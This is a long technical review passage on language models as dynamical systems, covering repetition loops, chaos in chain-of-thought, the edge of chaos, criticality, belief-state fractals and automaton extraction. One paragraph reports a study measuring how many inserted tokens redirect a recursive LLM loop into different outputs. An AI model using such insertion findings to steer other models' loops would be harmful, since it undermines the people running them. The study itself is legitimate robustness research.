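Raising the temperature breaks loops but eventually makes the text incoherent. Farid compared generated text with human writing, using repeated four-token phrases to detect repetition and another language model's predictions to detect incoherence. By these measures, 82 per cent of GPT-2's texts were coherent at T = 0.8, but fewer than 25 per cent were at either 0.6 or 0.9.

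He then used the escape theory to design controllers. One raised the temperature whenever it detected a loop. At a base temperature of 0.3, this reduced the share of texts that ended in exact loops from 68 to 6 per cent, but 94 per cent of the texts were still repetitive. Another controller deleted the text back to the start of the loop and sampled again. At a base temperature of 0.5, it removed every exact loop, but 91 per cent of the texts were repetitive. A third adjusted the temperature continuously in response to repetition and surprise. Between 21 and 83 per cent of its texts were coherent, which was no better than a fixed temperature of 0.8.

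According to Farid, the trap is in the context, while the controllers change only the randomness. After a single escape, the repeated phrases remain in the context and continue to make similar phrases more likely. He suggests changing the model's stored activations instead, but has not tested this. The theory accurately describes how a model leaves an exact loop, but exact loops are only part of what makes text repetitive.

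A model can also repeat the same reasoning without repeating the exact words. Farid gave 18 mathematics problems to Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that writes out its reasoning. It solved 61 per cent at the developer's recommended temperature of 0.6, 28 per cent at 0.2 and 22 per cent at 1.0. At 0.2 it never entered an exact loop, but it kept rechecking the same step in slightly different words, usually until it reached its output limit. With so few problems, the difference between 0.2 and 0.6 could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

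### Feeding whole texts back

In other experiments, a model's output from one request becomes its input for the next. According to Farid, Wang and co-authors found in 2025 that repeated paraphrasing tends to settle into a cycle of two versions, even with random sampling. The idea of an attractor fits this process better than it fits ordinary generation. If each round starts only from the latest paraphrase, the text doesn't have to grow, so it can return to an earlier state.

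Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, tested how easily text inserted into a recursive LLM loop can shift it to a different kind of output. The main experiments used gpt-4o-mini in 30-step loops. Kaplanski converted the texts to vectors, clustered them by similarity, and compared the final cluster of each run with an insertion to that of a matching run without one.

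When each output was added to the existing conversation, about 40 tokens of carefully chosen text were enough for half the runs to end in a different cluster. With longer insertions, the figure levelled off at about 67 per cent. But two runs with no insertion ended in different clusters about 35 per cent of the time through random sampling alone, so the insertion added at most about 32 percentage points.

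Whether a change lasted also depended on how much text the loop kept. When it kept only the latest 12,000 characters, inserting 400 tokens moved the process out of its original cluster and kept it out until the end in about 36 per cent of runs. When it kept the full history, the same insertion did this in about 50 per cent of runs, and inserting 1,500 tokens did so in 75 to 80 per cent. The shorter memory usually dropped the inserted text before the run ended.

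Loops that replace the old text at every step appeared much easier to redirect, but mainly because the inserted text became the next state. When the model could read the inserted text but the text did not replace the state, the final cluster changed in only 12 to 32 per cent of runs. An apparent attractor in such a loop therefore depends on both the model and the program that manages its memory. The clusters are attractors only in a loose sense, since they come from grouping similar texts and unperturbed runs often end in different clusters.

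### Is chain-of-thought reasoning chaotic?

Jaca and colleagues report signs of chaos in chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling. They made copies of the vectors that represent the prompt, changed each copy by a tiny random amount, and compared the resulting texts and final-layer vectors with one another.

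In about 90 per cent of pairs, the two runs produced identical tokens at first, and the distance between their vectors sometimes shrank. Then one token differed and became part of the context, and the runs quickly separated.

This is clear evidence of sensitivity, but chaos requires small differences to grow exponentially on average. The separation came in jumps, and exponential curves generally fitted it poorly. Jaca and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents a reliable estimate of the Lyapunov exponent, and propose using the time until the first different token instead. Under greedy decoding, a change too small to alter the top token at any step has no effect on the text. The changes they tested were also about as small as the gap between neighbouring numbers in the model's 16-bit arithmetic, so rounding may have contributed to the divergence.

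In experiments that limited how far back attention could reach, the runs never separated when each token could attend only to itself. With intermediate ranges, the altered prompt fell outside the range before it could change a token. With long ranges, the runs separated after a delay. These results show that attention carries the disturbance forward, as it must, because a transformer has no other way to pass information between positions.

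The remaining evidence is only suggestive. Plots of when the vectors returned close to earlier values contained short diagonal lines, which also appear in such plots for chaotic systems, and the final-layer vectors seemed to occupy far fewer dimensions than the 1,536 available. The estimated dimension depended on how the researchers measured distance, and they treat it as a sign of structure, not a precise value. The pattern also broke down when they sampled at a temperature of 0.6, within the 0.5 to 0.7 range that DeepSeek recommends for its R1 reasoning model.

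If a model sees only a fixed number of recent tokens, the text it generates under greedy decoding can be called chaotic only over a finite stretch. The model has finitely many possible contexts, so it must eventually repeat one, and from then on it cycles forever. The number of contexts is so large that this may never happen in practice.

Farid is inconsistent about whether the divergence of nearby generations has been measured. His table lists it as measured, citing Jaca and colleagues, but he writes in the text that nobody has measured the corresponding exponent for language models. He also describes work by Jones (2026), who avoids the thresholds by feeding back an average of the possible next tokens' vectors instead of one chosen token. Jones found period doubling and positive finite-time Lyapunov exponents in this version, which is a continuous map but no longer produces text the way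 language models normally do.

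## Do neural networks compute best between order and chaos?

A network that quickly settles into the same state whatever its input retains no information about that input. A strongly chaotic network also loses this information, because it turns tiny differences into unrelated states. In the late 1980s, several researchers suggested that the most useful computation happens between these extremes, at the "edge of chaos". Others have since applied the idea to a network's weights, its training data and the text it generates, and the evidence differs for each.

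### Langton's parameter and Packard's experiment

The idea took shape in work on cellular automata. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and a rule table gives its next state from its own state and those of its neighbours. Christopher Langton arranged the rules by a number λ, which for two-state automata is the fraction of table entries that produce a 1 (Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield, 1993, *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*). As λ rose from zero, typical rules produced first fixed patterns, then repeating ones, then long-lived irregular structures, and finally chaos. Computation requires storing and transmitting information, and Langton argued that rules near the transition between order and chaos were the most likely to support both over long times and distances.

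Norman Packard tested this with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best rules in a population, then recombines and mutates them. Each rule had to turn the whole row to 1s if it started with more 1s than 0s, and to 0s otherwise. This was difficult because each cell's update depended only on its own state and those of three neighbours on each side. After 100 generations, the rules clustered near λ = 0.24 and λ = 0.83, close to the transitions he had located at about 0.25 and 0.80. Packard concluded that evolution favours rules near the edge of chaos when they have to perform a complex computation.

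### The failed replication

Mitchell and colleagues ran a similar experiment 30 times, with 100 rules in each population and rows of 149 cells. Their final rules were most common near 0.43 and 0.57, and none lay in either transition region. A stricter scoring system and a mechanism that kept the population diverse made little difference.

The task's symmetry explains why good rules should have λ near ½. Swapping all the 0s and 1s in a row also swaps the correct answer, so a good rule should treat the two symbols alike. A rule with λ well below ½ produces too many 0s and can give the wrong answer for a row with a slight majority of 1s. The best rule that Mitchell and colleagues tested, designed by hand by other researchers, has λ of exactly ½ and scored 0.98. The best evolved rules scored about 0.95. Their λ was slightly above or below ½ because they relied on a shortcut, such as turning everything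 to 0 unless the row contained a large block of 1s, which they then expanded.

The replication removed the main experimental support for the claim that evolution moves towards the edge of chaos. It did not show that dynamics near a transition to chaos are useless for computation, because λ describes a rule table and predicts behaviour only on average. For example, in two automata where each cell's next state depends only on itself and its nearest neighbours, Rule 232 outputs the majority value of the three cells, and Rule 150 outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Both have λ = ½, but Rule 232 soon freezes into blocks while Rule 150 is chaotic. Langton meant λ for much larger sets of rules, but the same problem arises with the hand-designed rule, which is not chaotic even though the average rule with its λ is. Mitchell and colleagues never found out why Packard's results differed from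 theirs, and suspected that his algorithm had some mechanism he did not report.

### Complexity at the onset of chaos

The logistic map, u → ru(1 − u), gives a firmer result. Suppose an observer writes down 1 whenever u is above ½ and 0 otherwise. As r increases, the length of the repeating sequence keeps doubling until chaos begins at about r = 3.57.

| r | Sequence of symbols | Entropy rate (bits per symbol) | Statistical complexity (bits) |
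|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | Repeats every 2 symbols | 0 | 1 |
| 3.5 | Repeats every 4 symbols | 0 | 2 |
| 3.56 | Repeats every 8 symbols | 0 | 3 |
| About 3.57 | Never repeats | 0 | Infinite |
| 4 | Same as a fair coin | 1 | 0 |

In 1989, Crutchfield and Young plotted statistical complexity against randomness for this map and found a peak at the onset of chaos. In *Computation at the Onset of Chaos* (1990), they showed that finite-state models of the sequence at this point grow without limit, but a more powerful type of machine, with a memory stack, can describe the sequence finitely.

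The peak in the plot, which Crutchfield (2011) reproduces in *Between order and chaos*, would be at zero if the horizontal axis showed the true entropy rate. It appears at an intermediate level of randomness because the axis shows the entropy of blocks of 16 symbols, divided by 16, which counts some structure as randomness. For example, a sequence that repeats every 16 symbols is perfectly predictable, but it has 16 equally likely blocks and so appears at 4/16, or 0.25.

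Feldman, McTague and Crutchfield (2008), in *The Organization of Intrinsic Computation*, examine how complexity falls on the chaotic side of a similar map, the tent map. At certain settings, the map visits 2ⁿ regions in a fixed order and produces one random bit per cycle. The entropy rate is then h = 1/2ⁿ and the excess entropy is E = n, so

E = −log₂ h.

The Zero-One-Random process follows the same formula. In this family, the most structured processes are the least random ones.

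Feldman and colleagues found no single curve that relates complexity to randomness in every system, though some researchers had once hoped for one. Even within the logistic map, processes with the same entropy rate can have different excess entropies, and plots for models of magnets have quite different shapes.

Mitchell and colleagues distinguish "intrinsic" computation, meaning how a system stores and processes information, from performing a useful task. For example, the logistic map has a great deal of structure at the onset of chaos, but it doesn't perform a useful task.

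### When random networks become chaotic

A single number can mark the boundary between order and chaos in a neural network. Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers (1988) studied recurrent networks of N units in which this number is the gain, g. They drew the connection weights at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance g²/N.

The threshold is easiest to derive for a network that updates in steps, with hₜ₊₁ = tanh(Jhₜ), where J is the matrix of connections. Near zero, tanh has a slope of 1, so a small displacement δ becomes Jδ. Each entry of Jδ is a sum of N random terms and has variance g²‖δ‖²/N. Adding up the squares of all N entries gives, on average,

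‖Jδ‖² = g²‖δ‖².

Small displacements therefore shrink if g is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. The original model runs in continuous time but has the same threshold.

Activity that grows away from zero can still settle. The one-unit network gains two stable points when its weight passes 1, and Hopfield's symmetric connections guarantee that his network comes to rest. In a random network, the connection from one unit to another is unrelated to the connection back, so activity is not guaranteed to settle. Sompolinsky and colleagues showed that, in the limit of infinitely many units, activity becomes chaotic as soon as g exceeds 1. Finite networks can pass through fixed points or cycles before becoming chaotic as g increases.

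Schoenholz and colleagues (2017) applied similar reasoning to deep networks with random initial weights, where the signal passes through a different layer at each step. Let the weights have variance σ_w²/N, and let φ be the activation function. For two nearly identical inputs, each layer multiplies the squared distance between them by about

χ = σ_w² E[φ′(z)²].

This is the previous calculation with an extra factor for the slope φ′, averaged over the values z that typically reach the units. If χ is below 1, different inputs become alike, and if it is above 1, similar inputs separate. In the backward pass of training, each layer multiplies the squared length of the gradient by χ, so gradients vanish when χ is below 1 and explode when it is above 1.

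When χ is below 1, a difference survives for roughly 1/|ln χ| layers, which is about 9 layers for χ = 0.9 and about 99 for χ = 0.99. Schoenholz and colleagues found that networks much deeper than this could not be trained, so very deep networks of this type have to start close to the boundary between order and chaos.

### Why carrying a signal is not the same as computing

A layer that only rotates its input preserves every distance, so a stack of such layers can carry a signal to any depth without computing anything useful. Many computations need to discard information. An image classifier must give the same answer for thousands of photographs of cats, and the network with a three-bit memory works by pulling its states towards eight attractors. The networks that classified reviews kept a running tally along one direction while other disturbances faded. The number χ averages over all directions,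 so it can't capture this difference between them.

χ is an incomplete measure even of signal propagation. *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (2025) points out that a network at the edge of chaos can preserve the correlations between inputs while the strength of every signal quickly settles to the same level. A bright and a dim copy of the same picture would then become indistinguishable. According to the paper, the edge of chaos coincides with a second kind of critical behaviour, extreme sensitivity to changes in the weights, only when σ_w² = 1 and there are no biases. Under these conditions, signals in networks of tanh units fade slowly, with a mean square of about 1/(2ℓ) after ℓ layers.

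The criterion also applies to random weights, which training then changes. In Farid's measurements of Pythia, trained layers could magnify small changes much more than untrained ones. So although starting near the boundary can make a network trainable, it doesn't follow that the trained network should stay there.

### Training on data from the edge of chaos

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, applied the question to the training data rather than the network. They trained separate copies of a modified GPT-2 on different elementary cellular automata, in which each cell has one of two states and updates based only on itself and its nearest neighbours. Each model was trained on windows of 100 cells over 60 steps to predict a later row. They then froze the models' main layers and trained only new input and output layers on other tasks. The reasoning tasks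 involved patterns of shapes that changed colour, and in the hard version also rotated and moved.

They measured each automaton's complexity by the Lempel–Ziv method, which counts the distinct substrings in a sequence.

| Task | Measure of performance | Correlation with complexity | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy reasoning | Speed in reaching 80% accuracy | 0.73 | 54% |
| Hard reasoning | Speed in reaching 80% accuracy | 0.39 | 15% |
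| Predicting chess moves | Final accuracy | 0.44 | 19% |
| Nim, a game of removing objects from heaps | Speed in reaching 20% accuracy | 0.63 | 40% |

More complex data generally helped, but these correlations do not show a peak in performance between order and chaos. Lempel–Ziv complexity is highest for random sequences, so a positive correlation means more random-looking data tended to give better results. The evidence for a decline at the chaotic end comes from particular rules, such as 105, 146 and 150, which led to poor results on hard reasoning and chess.

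Zhang and colleagues suggest that these rules are too random to predict. But every elementary automaton is deterministic, and an eight-entry table can predict the next row exactly from the current one. Rules 105 and 150 depend on whether the number of 1s among three cells is odd or even, a type of function that is often hard to learn by gradient descent. The poor results for these two rules may reflect this difficulty rather than chaos as such.

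The amount of training is another confound. Training ended early once a model stopped improving, and models trained on more complex rules needed more data to converge, so they may have done better partly because they trained for longer. A fairer comparison would give every model the same number of updates. On the reasoning tasks, nearly all models eventually reached almost perfect accuracy, so the complexity of the rules affected how fast they learned rather than their final accuracy.

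As a control, the researchers shuffled the order of the rows, and the resulting models learned the easy task more slowly. This suggests that the patterns within rows are not enough to explain the benefit, although shuffling also removes the relationship the model is supposed to learn. The paper cites Mitchell and colleagues' 1993 study as support for the edge of chaos, but that study found the opposite.

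Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) ran a related but larger experiment in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*. Small random neural networks supplied the update rules, and each training sequence used a new rule, so the model had to infer it from the context. The model trained on 164 million tokens of these sequences, then on ordinary text, code or mathematics, with all its main weights free to change in this second stage. In a model with 3 billion weights, the first stage lowered perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, by about 6 per cent on educational web text. It also worked better than a first stage using 1.6 billion tokens of natural text. The benefits for reasoning were smaller. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share solved in at least one of 32 attempts rose from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent.

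Lee and colleagues measured complexity by how far a standard program, gzip, could compress the sequences. For web text, the best automata produced sequences that compressed to more than 50 per cent of their original size. For code, the best band was 30 to 40 per cent. Web text itself compressed to 60 to 70 per cent, and code to 32 per cent. This is evidence against a single ideal complexity, and suggests that the best training data resemble the target in complexity. But two kinds of target are too few to establish a general rule, and the band above 50 per cent had no upper limit, so the experiment could not show where more randomness becomes harmful.

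### Criticality in brains and language models

Physicists call the boundary between two phases a critical point if fluctuations there occur at every scale. The sizes of these fluctuations often follow a power law, in which the frequency of size s is proportional to s^(−τ) for some exponent τ. *Convergent Discovery of Critical Phenomena Mathematics Across Disciplines* (2026) describes the hypothesis that brains operate near such a point, where networks respond to the widest range of input strengths and have the largest repertoire of activity patterns.

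The best-known evidence comes from John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz, who in 2003 recorded bursts of activity in slices of rat cortex. The sizes of these "neuronal avalanches" followed a power law with an exponent close to 3/2. Theory predicts this value if each active neuron triggers one other on average, so that activity neither dies out quickly nor explodes.

Power laws can also arise without a critical point. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and at each step has an equal chance of doubling or stopping. The probability that it reaches 2ᵏ is 1/2ᵏ, so the probability that it reaches a size s is 1/s, which is a power law. Jonathan Touboul and Alain Destexhe have shown that neurons that fire independently but share a fluctuating input can produce avalanche-like statistics. A power law in brain recordings is therefore consistent with criticality but does not establish it. Stronger evidence would come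 from changing the strength of the connections and checking whether several properties change together as the theory predicts.

Power laws in language can arise from its branching structure. If sentences grow from a branching tree, two words a distance d apart typically have a common ancestor about log₂ d levels up. If the correlation falls by a fixed factor at each level, it falls as a power of d. For example, with a factor of 0.8 per level in each direction, doubling the distance adds one level up and one down, which multiplies the correlation by 0.64 whatever the starting distance. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) reports power laws of this kind with no apparent critical temperature. This complicates the interpretation of work by Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima, who argued in 2024 that language models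 have a critical phase transition as the sampling temperature varies. GPT-2 writes coherent text only in a narrow range of temperatures, which is compatible with such a transition but would also result from a gradual trade-off between repetition and incoherence.

*Critical dynamics governs deep learning* (Vock and Meisel, 2025) analyses more than 80 models and reports that successful designs have moved closer to criticality over a decade. Newer models also differ in size, training data and many design details, so this trend does not show that criticality caused their success. The paper also reports that adding criticality as an explicit training goal improved accuracy and robustness, which is more direct evidence that criticality helps.

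Some studies use "criticality" to mean a moment in training. *Learning-at-Criticality in Large Language Models for Quantum Field Theory and Beyond* (2025) trained a language model on a single addition problem in base 7. The model's accuracy on 128 new problems was highest around the time it learned to solve the original one, then declined with further training. This shows the value of stopping training at the right time, but not that the model's internal dynamics were between order and chaos.

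*Self-organised* criticality is a narrower idea, in which a system reaches a critical state without anyone adjusting it. In the standard example, grains fall slowly onto a sandpile until its slopes become so steep that avalanches of all sizes carry away as much sand as arrives. *PLDR-LLMs Reason At Self-Organized Criticality* (2026) applies the term to small language models, even though the researchers had to tune the learning rate and the length of its warm-up period to keep the models near the supposed critical state. A model away from this state reached a lower loss, which the paper attributes to overfitting because the model generated poor text.

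The edge of stability is a separate threshold, which concerns the size of training steps rather than the spread of signals. Self-organised criticality also differs from self-organisation in the sense of rising statistical complexity. A sandpile that has already reached its critical state can keep producing avalanches while its complexity stays constant, and an automaton can develop spiral waves, with a clear rise in complexity, without being at a critical point.

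## How do the two frameworks connect, and how much depends on the observer?

A recurrent network and an ideal observer both update a state each time a token arrives. The ideal observer's state is a belief, and each token has its own map for updating that belief. The process randomly determines which map is applied next, which makes this an iterated function system. *Hidden Markov Process* described hidden Markov processes this way in 2006, and *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2020) uses the same description to bring attractors into computational mechanics.

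### Belief updating as a dynamical system

Suppose someone turns a coin over with probability 0.3 at each step, and a faulty sensor reports the wrong face one time in ten. Let b be an observer's probability that the coin now shows heads. At the next step the coin will show heads with probability q = 0.3 + 0.4b, so the two maps are

after a report of heads: b → 0.9q / (0.1 + 0.8q)

after a report of tails: b → 0.1q / (0.9 − 0.8q).

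Each denominator is the probability of that report. Both maps bring different beliefs closer together, with every report shrinking the difference in log-odds between two beliefs to at most 40 per cent of its previous value. If one observer starts 90 per cent sure of heads and another 90 per cent sure of tails, their log-odds differ by 4.39 at first and by at most 0.045 after five reports. The starting belief soon stops mattering, and all beliefs approach the same attractor.

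Jurgens and Crutchfield draw on a theorem that guarantees a unique long-run distribution of beliefs if the maps contract on average and meet some technical conditions. Some maps can therefore contract only weakly. In the earlier generator with hidden states A and B, observing a 1 hardly brings together two beliefs that are both close to certainty about B, but observing a 0 always resets the belief to certainty about A.

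The attractor for the faulty sensor is a fractal. After a report of heads, b lies between 0.79 and 0.95, and after a report of tails it lies between 0.05 and 0.21. The report before that narrows the range. Two reports of heads put b between 0.936 and 0.951, while tails followed by heads puts it between 0.808 and 0.848. Each earlier report splits the ranges again, leaving gaps at every scale. Different beliefs give different forecasts, so every point of the attractor is a separate causal state, even though the coin has only two faces.

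A fractal in a network's hidden states is weaker evidence of learning than it might seem. Kolen points out in *Fool's Gold* that most common recurrent networks are nonlinear iterated function systems. For example, if a one-unit network with w = 0.5 receives an input of +1 or −1 at every step, its state always lies between 0.46 and 0.91 or between −0.91 and −0.46, depending on the last input. Earlier inputs split these ranges again. Tosses of a fair coin would therefore drive this untrained unit onto a fractal, although predicting a fair coin takes no memory. A match between the hidden states and the correct beliefs does count as evidence, and the probes on Mess3 tested for this match.

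### The size of an infinite set of beliefs

Statistical complexity is infinite when the causal states form a fractal like this one, so it can't distinguish one such process from another. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021), in *Divergent Predictive States*, replace it with the statistical complexity dimension, d. Suppose an observer records beliefs only to within a cell of width ε and treats each cell as a state. As ε shrinks, the complexity of this approximate predictor grows as

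C(ε) ≈ d log₂(1/ε).

The dimension is therefore the number of extra bits of memory needed for each extra binary digit of precision.

Lyapunov exponents make it possible to calculate d without counting cells. After n reports there are about 2^(hn) typical sequences, where h is the entropy rate. Each sequence confines the belief to an interval whose width is about 2^(λn), where λ is the Lyapunov exponent in bits and is negative. If the intervals do not overlap, comparing their number with their width gives

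d = h/|λ|.

For the faulty sensor, h is 0.95 bits and λ is −2.89 bits, so an average report shrinks a small difference between beliefs to 13 per cent of its size. The dimension is 0.33. The random choice of map spreads beliefs out at a rate equal to the entropy rate, taking the role that a positive exponent has in a chaotic system.

Beliefs about three or more hidden states have several exponents, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, ordered from the weakest contraction to the strongest. The corresponding formula is

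d ≤ k + (h + λ₁ + … + λₖ)/|λₖ₊₁|,

where k is the largest number for which the bracket stays positive. If it stays positive when every exponent is included, the bound is simply the number of dimensions available. In one of Jurgens and Crutchfield's examples, the beliefs form the Sierpinski triangle, with h = 1.585 bits and two exponents of −1 bit. This gives k = 1 and a dimension of 1.585.

The beliefs derived from a generator can also be more complicated than the process. Another of their examples has the maps b → b/3 and b → (b + 2)/3. Its beliefs form the Cantor set, which is what remains of a line after repeatedly removing the middle third of every piece, and the formula gives a dimension of 1/1.585, or 0.63. But the two symbols are equally likely whatever the belief, so the process is a fair coin. All the beliefs give the same forecasts, so they merge into one causal state and the complexity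 dimension is 0. The fractal comes from the chosen generator, so a researcher who derives a belief geometry from a generator should check that different beliefs lead to different forecasts before expecting a network to represent it.

### When histories lead to the same belief

The formula for d counts every history as leading to a different belief. If the ranges of two maps overlap, different histories can lead to the same belief, and the formula gives only an upper bound. Jurgens and Crutchfield examined this in a three-state family with the same matrices as Mess3. If every hidden state emits all three tokens with equal probability, the tokens carry no information about the state, the belief never leaves the centre of the triangle, and the true dimension is 0. But if the generator also rarely changes state, the formula gives a bound of 2, the largest possible value.

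A very small change in the token probabilities can make the true dimension jump from 0 to nearly 2, while all the beliefs stay within a tiny region. Jurgens and Crutchfield therefore recommend considering the attractor's size as well as its dimension. A network with limited precision might represent such a region as a single point.

Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021), in *Ambiguity Rate of Hidden Markov Processes*, correct for overlap by subtracting the ambiguity rate, hₐ. This is the uncertainty about the previous causal state and the latest symbol that remains when only the current causal state is known. For beliefs on a line, the corrected dimension is

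d = (h − hₐ)/|λ|.

For the generator with states A and B, every 0 erases the count of 1s before it. The process loses distinctions between pasts as fast as it creates them, so hₐ equals h, at 0.68 bits. The dimension is therefore 0, even though there are infinitely many causal states. Jurgens and Crutchfield give an informal argument for the one-dimensional formula and conjecture that the same correction works in higher dimensions.

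### From trajectories to symbols

To apply computational mechanics to a continuous system, researchers first have to turn its motion into symbols. They divide the state space into a set of regions, called a partition, and record which region the state is in at each step. The study of the resulting sequences is called symbolic dynamics.

The doubling map, a simple example, doubles a number u between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6 and then 0.2. Small differences double at each step, so the Lyapunov exponent is 1 bit per step. In binary, each step deletes the first digit of u. If the partition divides the interval at ½, each symbol is the current first digit, and the whole sequence spells out the starting number. A partition is generating if the symbol sequence identifies the starting point, apart from exceptions with zero probability, so it loses no information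 in the long run.

The table compares three partitions of the doubling map, for starting points chosen evenly between 0 and 1.

| Partition | Generating? | Entropy rate (bits per symbol) | Causal states | Statistical complexity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided at ½ | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Divided at ⅓ and ⅔ | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1.585 |
| Divided at ¼ | No | 0.70 | Infinitely many | 3.59 |

Dividing at ¼ loses information. For example, states that start at ⅓ and ⅔ both stay above ¼ forever, so they produce the same sequence. The best predictor of these symbols has to count the steps since the state was last below ¼, and it is the most complex of the three although it has the least to predict.

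All generating partitions of a system give the same entropy rate, and in many chaotic systems this rate equals the sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents. Randomness can therefore be a property of the system rather than of the measurement. Statistical complexity, however, can depend on the choice of partition. The first two partitions both preserve everything about the trajectory, yet the process produced by one requires no memory to predict, while the process produced by the other requires 1.585 bits.

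### Extracting automata from recurrent networks

A finite automaton has a limited number of states and a rule that gives the next state for each input symbol. In the early 1990s, researchers began to extract automata from trained recurrent networks. They recorded a network's hidden states, grouped nearby ones into clusters, and noted which cluster each symbol led to. The method suits a network such as the three-bit memory, whose eight attractors correspond to eight automaton states. In Ceni and colleagues' graphs of attractors, the states are determined by the network's dynamics rather than by a clustering rule.

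Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, adapted a technique that starts with many states and merges those that appear equivalent. Their method recovered faithful automata from networks trained on each language in the Tomita benchmark, a standard set of simple formal languages. Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, extracted finite-state descriptions from a network trained to predict language.

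Kolen argues that distance is the wrong criterion for clustering hidden states. Two states of an automaton are the same only if they give the same outputs for all future inputs, which is close to the definition of a causal state. Nearby hidden states can fail this test. Kolen ran a chaotic three-unit network from a thousand starting points within a radius of 0.01. Its output was A or B, depending on the sign of one unit. By the seventh step the points lay on both sides of the boundary between the outputs, and by the fiftieth they had spread across the whole attractor. Smaller clusters only delay this separation. An extracted automaton would seem to choose its next state at random, although the network is deterministic.

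Some networks also perform tasks that no finite automaton can. In *Representation Beyond Finite States*, Wiles, Blair and Bodén describe recurrent networks that learn to predict languages that require unlimited counting, such as any number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s. The networks use how their state moves before it settles, which a list of attractors would leave out. A finite automaton could describe these networks correctly only for strings up to some length.

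### The observers' paradox

Kolen and Pollack (1993), in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, argue that a physical system has no computational complexity of its own, because the complexity depends on how someone measures the system. Their example is a point moving round a circle at constant speed. An observer checks it at regular intervals and writes *r* if it is on the right and *l* if it is on the left. The record consists of alternating runs of *r* and *l* of nearly equal length, and a slower point gives longer runs.

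Together, the records of points moving at all possible speeds form a context-free language. Recognising it requires matching two counts of unlimited size, which a finite automaton can't do but a machine with a memory stack can. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, each record has three runs of nearly equal length. The language is then context-sensitive, a more complex class, because recognising it requires matching three unlimited counts. The motion is the same in both cases, so Kolen and Pollack conclude that neither the number of states nor the complexity class is an objective property of the system.

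Part of this result depends on combining different speeds. If a single point completes a circle in exactly 12 observations, two regions give six rs and six ls, while three regions give runs of four. Both sequences repeat every 12 symbols and have 12 causal states and a complexity of 3.585 bits. Kolen and Pollack anticipate this objection with a single system whose speed drifts chaotically, producing runs of many lengths. But if the speed never falls below some minimum, the runs have a maximum length and a large finite automaton can describe either sequence, so the change of class depends on allowing runs of unlimited length.

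The broader objection still holds, because the doubling map example doesn't depend on that assumption. One reply, which Crutchfield emphasises, is that the epsilon-machine of a process is unique. This removes any arbitrariness in the choice of model, but not in the choice of symbols. Restricting the choice to generating partitions doesn't remove that arbitrariness either, since two of them gave different complexities for the doubling map. Generating partitions are also hard to find for systems with many dimensions.

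How much this matters depends on where the symbols come from. A language model's inputs and outputs are already tokens, so the complexity of the text it generates has a clear meaning once the vocabulary is fixed. The complexity estimates from the fly recordings depend on both the voltage and the chosen threshold, and a different threshold could change the comparison between waking and anaesthetised flies. The same caution applies to any complexity calculated from a network's clustered activations.

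### Systems with inputs and actions

An epsilon-machine describes a process that has no inputs. Its counterpart for a system with inputs is the epsilon-transducer, which groups histories that give the same probabilities for future outputs under every possible sequence of future inputs. For a deterministic network, this is the criterion Kolen recommends for defining automaton states.

*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) uses transducers to distinguish three kinds of model. A model of the environment predicts observations for any future actions. A model of the agent predicts actions for any future observations. A joint model predicts the actions and observations that occur when that agent interacts with that environment.

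The three can differ greatly in size. In their example, the environment contains a hidden bit. The agent can either reset the bit to a random value or leave it alone, and it receives a noisy reading after each action. If the readings are correct 90 per cent of the time, successive readings of 1 raise the probability that the bit is 1 from 0.9 to 0.988, then 0.9986, and so on without end. A model that must allow for any sequence of actions therefore has infinitely many causal states. But this agent always resets the bit, leaves it alone for one or two steps, and resets it again, so the joint process has only five causal states.

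Baltieri and colleagues also define a restricted model of the environment, which covers only the actions this agent might take and sends all others to a single "unsupported" state. They prove that the joint model fully determines the restricted model, which can have at most one more state than the joint model. In the example, the restricted model has six states.

A compact set of beliefs inside an agent may therefore describe the agent's own habits as much as its environment. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to test the agent's predictions for actions it does not normally take. Passive prediction has a similar limitation. The causal states of the Zero-One-Random process do not specify what a trained network should do after 111, because the process never produces that sequence.

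### What to observe while a network learns

The sequence a network generates at each training checkpoint is a natural observable for studying what the network has learned to predict. It is not enough to determine what the network will learn next, because networks with identical outputs can have different weights.

For example, the output of the network with two weights and the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² depends only on the product of the weights. Weights of 1.6 and 0.4 have the same product, 0.64, as two weights of 0.8, so the two networks behave identically and both have a loss of 0.065. After one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.95, the loss of the first rises to 0.21 and that of the second falls to 0.012. The product alone is therefore not enough to predict training, but the product and the sum of the squared weights together are, because the current values of these two numbers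 determine their next values.

Rosario Freytes (2026), in *Architecture Before the Formula*, reports a similar result for a simplified attention model. Two measurements of how easily later parts of the network can use certain information are together enough to predict how they will change during training, but one alone is not. Rosario Freytes also argues that no single criterion for when two computations are equivalent is right for every scientific question, although the chosen criterion mathematically determines the answer.

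A transducer could make the choice explicit by treating the training data as the input and the network's predictions as the output. Two sets of weights would then be in the same state only if they led to the same predictions under every possible sequence of future training data. The two networks with a product of 0.64 would count as different. A restricted version would compare weights only on the data the network will receive, so it could merge states that the full version separates.
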